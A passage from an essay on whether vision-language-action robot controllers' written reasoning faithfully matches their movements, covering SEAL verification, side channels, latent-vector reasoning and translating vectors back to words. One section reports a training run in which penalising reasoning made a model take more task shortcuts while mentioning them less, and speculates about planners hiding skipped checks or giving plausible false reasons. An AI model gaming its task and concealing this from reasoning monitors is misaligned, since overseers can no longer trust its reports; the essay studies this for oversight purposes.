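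On LIBERO-90, this controller succeeded more often than one trained on every kind of note, and it wrote about half as many tokens. But the selection favoured short descriptions of the movement, the gripper's position and the current subtask over longer explanations of why the robot should act that way. In the kitchen, it might keep "move left" and drop "because the kettle is in the way". The remaining notes would be more closely tied to the movement but less useful to someone who wants to know the reason for it.

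### Choosing the movement that fits the text

A robot can also check its movements against its text before making them. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, SEAL, for a version of the π0 controller that writes its own plan. On familiar tasks, the plans from one version of this model were always right. Most failures occurred because the arm did something else, such as picking up the cream cheese when the plan named the soup.

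Each time the model writes a new step, SEAL does the following:

1. It samples ten candidate sequences of movements.
2. It runs each one in a simulator until the model would stop to write again.
3. It gives GPT-4o the written step, an image from the start of the task and the predicted final image, and asks whether the movements achieved the step.
4. It executes the first sequence that passes.

With SEAL, the arm succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts at familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar steps, using ten candidates instead of one raised success by 15 percentage points. When the researchers changed the camera viewpoint and the background, success was only 45%, but that was more than 17 points above the next-best method.

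Selection makes the text a cause of the action. If the plan named the butter instead of the soup, GPT-4o would pass different movements and the arm would do something different. This works only if the candidates include a suitable one. In the real-robot test by Jiang and colleagues, π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8% of trials. If ten candidates each had that chance independently, at least one would go for the right object with probability

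1 − (1 − 0.108)¹⁰ ≈ 0.68

The probability would be only 12% at GR00T N1.7's simulation score of 1.3%. Candidates for the same scene probably resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower.

Selection doesn't ensure that the text gives the planner's true reason. If the planner chose the red mug because it came first in a list but wrote that it was dirty, SEAL would make sure the arm took the red mug but would leave the false reason in the log. SEAL also enforces only what GPT-4o can check from two images. An arm told to carry the mug around a laptop could carry it over the laptop and still pass, because the final image would look the same.

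With ten candidates, the calculation took 347 milliseconds, most of it waiting for GPT-4o. The experiments also used copies of the simulator itself to predict outcomes, so the predictions were about as accurate as possible. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. Wu and colleagues add that the verifier can be wrong about fine contact between gripper and object, or about partly hidden objects. Like other models that detect success from images, the verifier would probably be least reliable for a doubtful grip, such as the one in the kitchen log.

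### What a robot loses without its side channels

A builder could make the message the only thing the receiver gets, instead of checking the movement against the message. Planners that receive only a text description already work this way, so they can't account for a kettle that the description left out.

The loss is greater for a controller. An ordinary kitchen instruction selects one of perhaps a thousand sensible actions, which takes about 10 bits. Specifying the gripper's position and angle takes six numbers, or about 60 bits if each has a thousand possible values. Speed, force and route would take more. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, call language "a poor carrier for the precise geometric and dynamical structure" that movements require. They also point out that one written step has to cover many batches of movement, so it gives little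 guidance about what the arm should do at a given moment.

The planner could write the six numbers into its message, much as older robot software does. But an arm with no camera input would act on those numbers even if they were out of date. At one message per second, an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second covers 20 centimetres between messages. If someone nudged the mug in that time, the gripper would close on empty space.

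A milder version would remove only the side channels that can convey the goal, such as the overall task in π0.7's prompt or the original instruction that DeepThinkVLA reads. The subtask or the written text would then be the only explicit statement of what to do, and the robot could still use the camera to guide its grip. In familiar scenes it could also infer a goal from the image, so the builder would need training data with several goals for each scene.

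This version has a drawback too. When Trinh and colleagues swapped the objects in DeepThinkVLA's text, the arm still completed the original task about three-quarters of the time, probably helped by the correct instruction. Without that instruction, it would have had less information for correcting the faulty text. Foutter and colleagues' planner doesn't meet their strict definition of faithfulness either, because it can use the image at every stage.

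### When following the text is dangerous

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. When text strongly influences the driving, as in Alpamayo 1.5, errors in the text reach the car's movements. Errors do less harm in a model like ORION, where the meaning of the text has no influence on the driving, but nobody can use that text to explain what the car did.

How serious the trade-off is depends on whether the text or the scene is the better guide. Let *f* be the share of decisions in which the robot follows its text, and suppose it otherwise does what the scene suggests. If *e₁* is the error rate of the text and *e₂* is the error rate of acting on the scene alone, the robot's overall error rate is

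*E* = *f* × *e₁* + (1 − *f*) × *e₂*

Suppose a kitchen planner names the wrong mug 2% of the time, and an arm that always takes the usual mug would be wrong 10% of the time. If the arm always follows the planner's text instead, its errors fall from 10% to 2%, so faithfulness and safety don't conflict. But if the planner were wrong 20% of the time, following it would double the arm's errors.

This probably explains why SEAL improved performance, since its plans were nearly always right but its movements were often wrong. ORION is closer to the opposite case. Within 10 metres of a red light, only 54% of its texts that mentioned a light gave the right colour, so a car that followed those texts would often have driven through the red light.

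The formula assumes that the robot is equally likely to follow right and wrong text. A better robot would follow its text except when the text was wrong, so it would need a way to detect errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching invented objects before the text reaches the part of the model that plans the path, or limiting the influence of text on safety-critical decisions. In the kitchen, a separate program could stop the arm whenever a hand came near, regardless of the planner's instructions, and the log would have to record each stop.

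### Penalising what the text reveals

A model can also learn to leave things out if training penalises it for mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

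During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone monitoring the reasoning could have concluded that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures suggest that for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model took about 11 silently and discussed 89. If the 26% rise applies to the same shortcuts, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent and 80 discussed. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while discussed ones would have fallen by about 10%. The much larger fall in shortcut-related terms suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

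In a comparable run after Google removed the thoughts from view, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Similarly, a kitchen robot's planner might sometimes skip checking the grip to save time. If training penalises notes such as "no need to check the grip", the planner may stop writing them but still skip the check. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, which measures how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model with more control over its text can presumably leave things out more easily.

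Pinocchio's reward also grades the reasoning, so it could have a similar effect. However, it discourages text that contradicts the image or the path, whereas Google's penalty discouraged text that revealed a shortcut. Pinocchio therefore wouldn't reward a planner for writing "keep going" as it brakes. But its critic can compare a justification only with the image, the other text and the path. If the planner chose the red mug because it stood nearer the middle of the image, such a critic might reject that reason as irrelevant and accept "the red mug is dirty". Training could then replace an odd but true reason with a plausible one.

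If builders leave the planner's private notes out of the reward, they lose a direct way to correct false or confused notes, even when those errors affect the robot's movements. They can still grade the outcome and the instruction that the planner sends to the controller. This may not protect the notes completely, since the same network usually writes both notes and instructions, and grading the instructions may also change how it writes the notes.

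### Replacing the words with vectors

All these methods assume that robots will keep writing text, but writing takes time and robots can often act without it. The model in *TacitVLA* (2026) learns from reasoning text but acts without waiting for any. The paper reports that it succeeds as often as a model that writes its reasoning first, and responds as quickly as one that never learned to reason. If such a robot wrote an explanation for the log, it would do so after it had moved.

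Other models keep a reasoning step but do it in latent vectors. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) converts both written and visual reasoning into continuous vectors, which shortens the wait before each action. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast-ThinkAct* up to 89.3% less delay than leading models that write their reasoning. A reduction of that size would cut a five-second step, as in the original embodied chain of thought, to about half a second.

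Accuracy is another argument for vectors. In Wu, Matsushima and Ota's method, the controller produces up to two "thoughts", each compressed into 128 numbers, before a batch of 16 actions. During training, a second copy of the controller must also use these numbers to predict the right movements. The copy's parameters are a running average of the original's. This training discourages codes that only the original controller can use.

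On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the LIBERO tasks in several ways, the controller had a success rate of 39.3% when objects were in new positions, compared with 26.8% for π0.5. When the task itself changed, the rates were 37.1% and 24.8%. The paper also reports gains in average subtask success of 40.4% and 26.3% on two real robots, with ten attempts per task on the first. Each of the paper's four ablations removes one component, but none replaces the vectors with text. The results therefore show that the whole method works well, but they don't show that text would have done worse than the vectors.

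The results on the changed tasks complicate the case for readable messages. The controller with vectors did better than π0.5 at pursuing a new goal in a familiar scene, so the user's instruction apparently had more influence on its actions. But its reasoning between the instruction and the movement consists of numbers that the method never turns into words.

### Turning the vectors back into words

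People can still learn something from the vectors. Wu, Matsushima and Ota reduced them to points on a plot while a robot waited to pick up a pair of green socks. The points stayed close together as someone threw other objects into view, but moved sharply to another region when the green socks appeared. They then moved through separate regions for picking up and putting down. In another test, someone threw the socks from left to right during an attempt, and the points moved towards the region associated with socks on the right.

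An engineer could use a plot like this to see roughly when the robot's internal state changed and compare the timing with the video. But the researchers could label the regions only because they knew what the robot was doing at the time. Like the probes described earlier, the plot doesn't show what any one vector contributed to the movement.

Fast-ThinkAct learns latent plans from a teacher model that reasons explicitly, and these plans can be translated back into words. If the translation is faithful, this could combine short delays with a readable log.

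A translation adds another place where the record can fail. Suppose a translator turns the vector *v* into a sentence *t*, and the controller uses *v* to choose the action *a*. For the sentence to be complete in the sense defined earlier, it must satisfy

*I*( *a* ; *v* | *t* ) ≈ 0

Two vectors that both translate to "pick up the red mug" could lead to different grips or speeds, which an ordinary instruction would also leave open. A more realistic requirement would cover only what the sentence specifies, such as the choice of mug.

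The translator might also write a sensible sentence without using much of the vector. If it was trained on many kitchen tasks, "pick up the red mug" is a good guess whatever the vector contains. An engineer could check by giving the translator a vector from a different moment. If the sentence stays the same, it probably comes from the translator's training. The engineer could then alter the original vector until the translation names the blue mug, and see whether the arm takes the blue one.

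Sending a readable sentence to the log and a vector to the controller would keep the vector's speed and precision, but it would also make the vector a side channel. If the controller learned to take the choice of mug from the vector, the sentence could name the right mug every time without affecting the arm.
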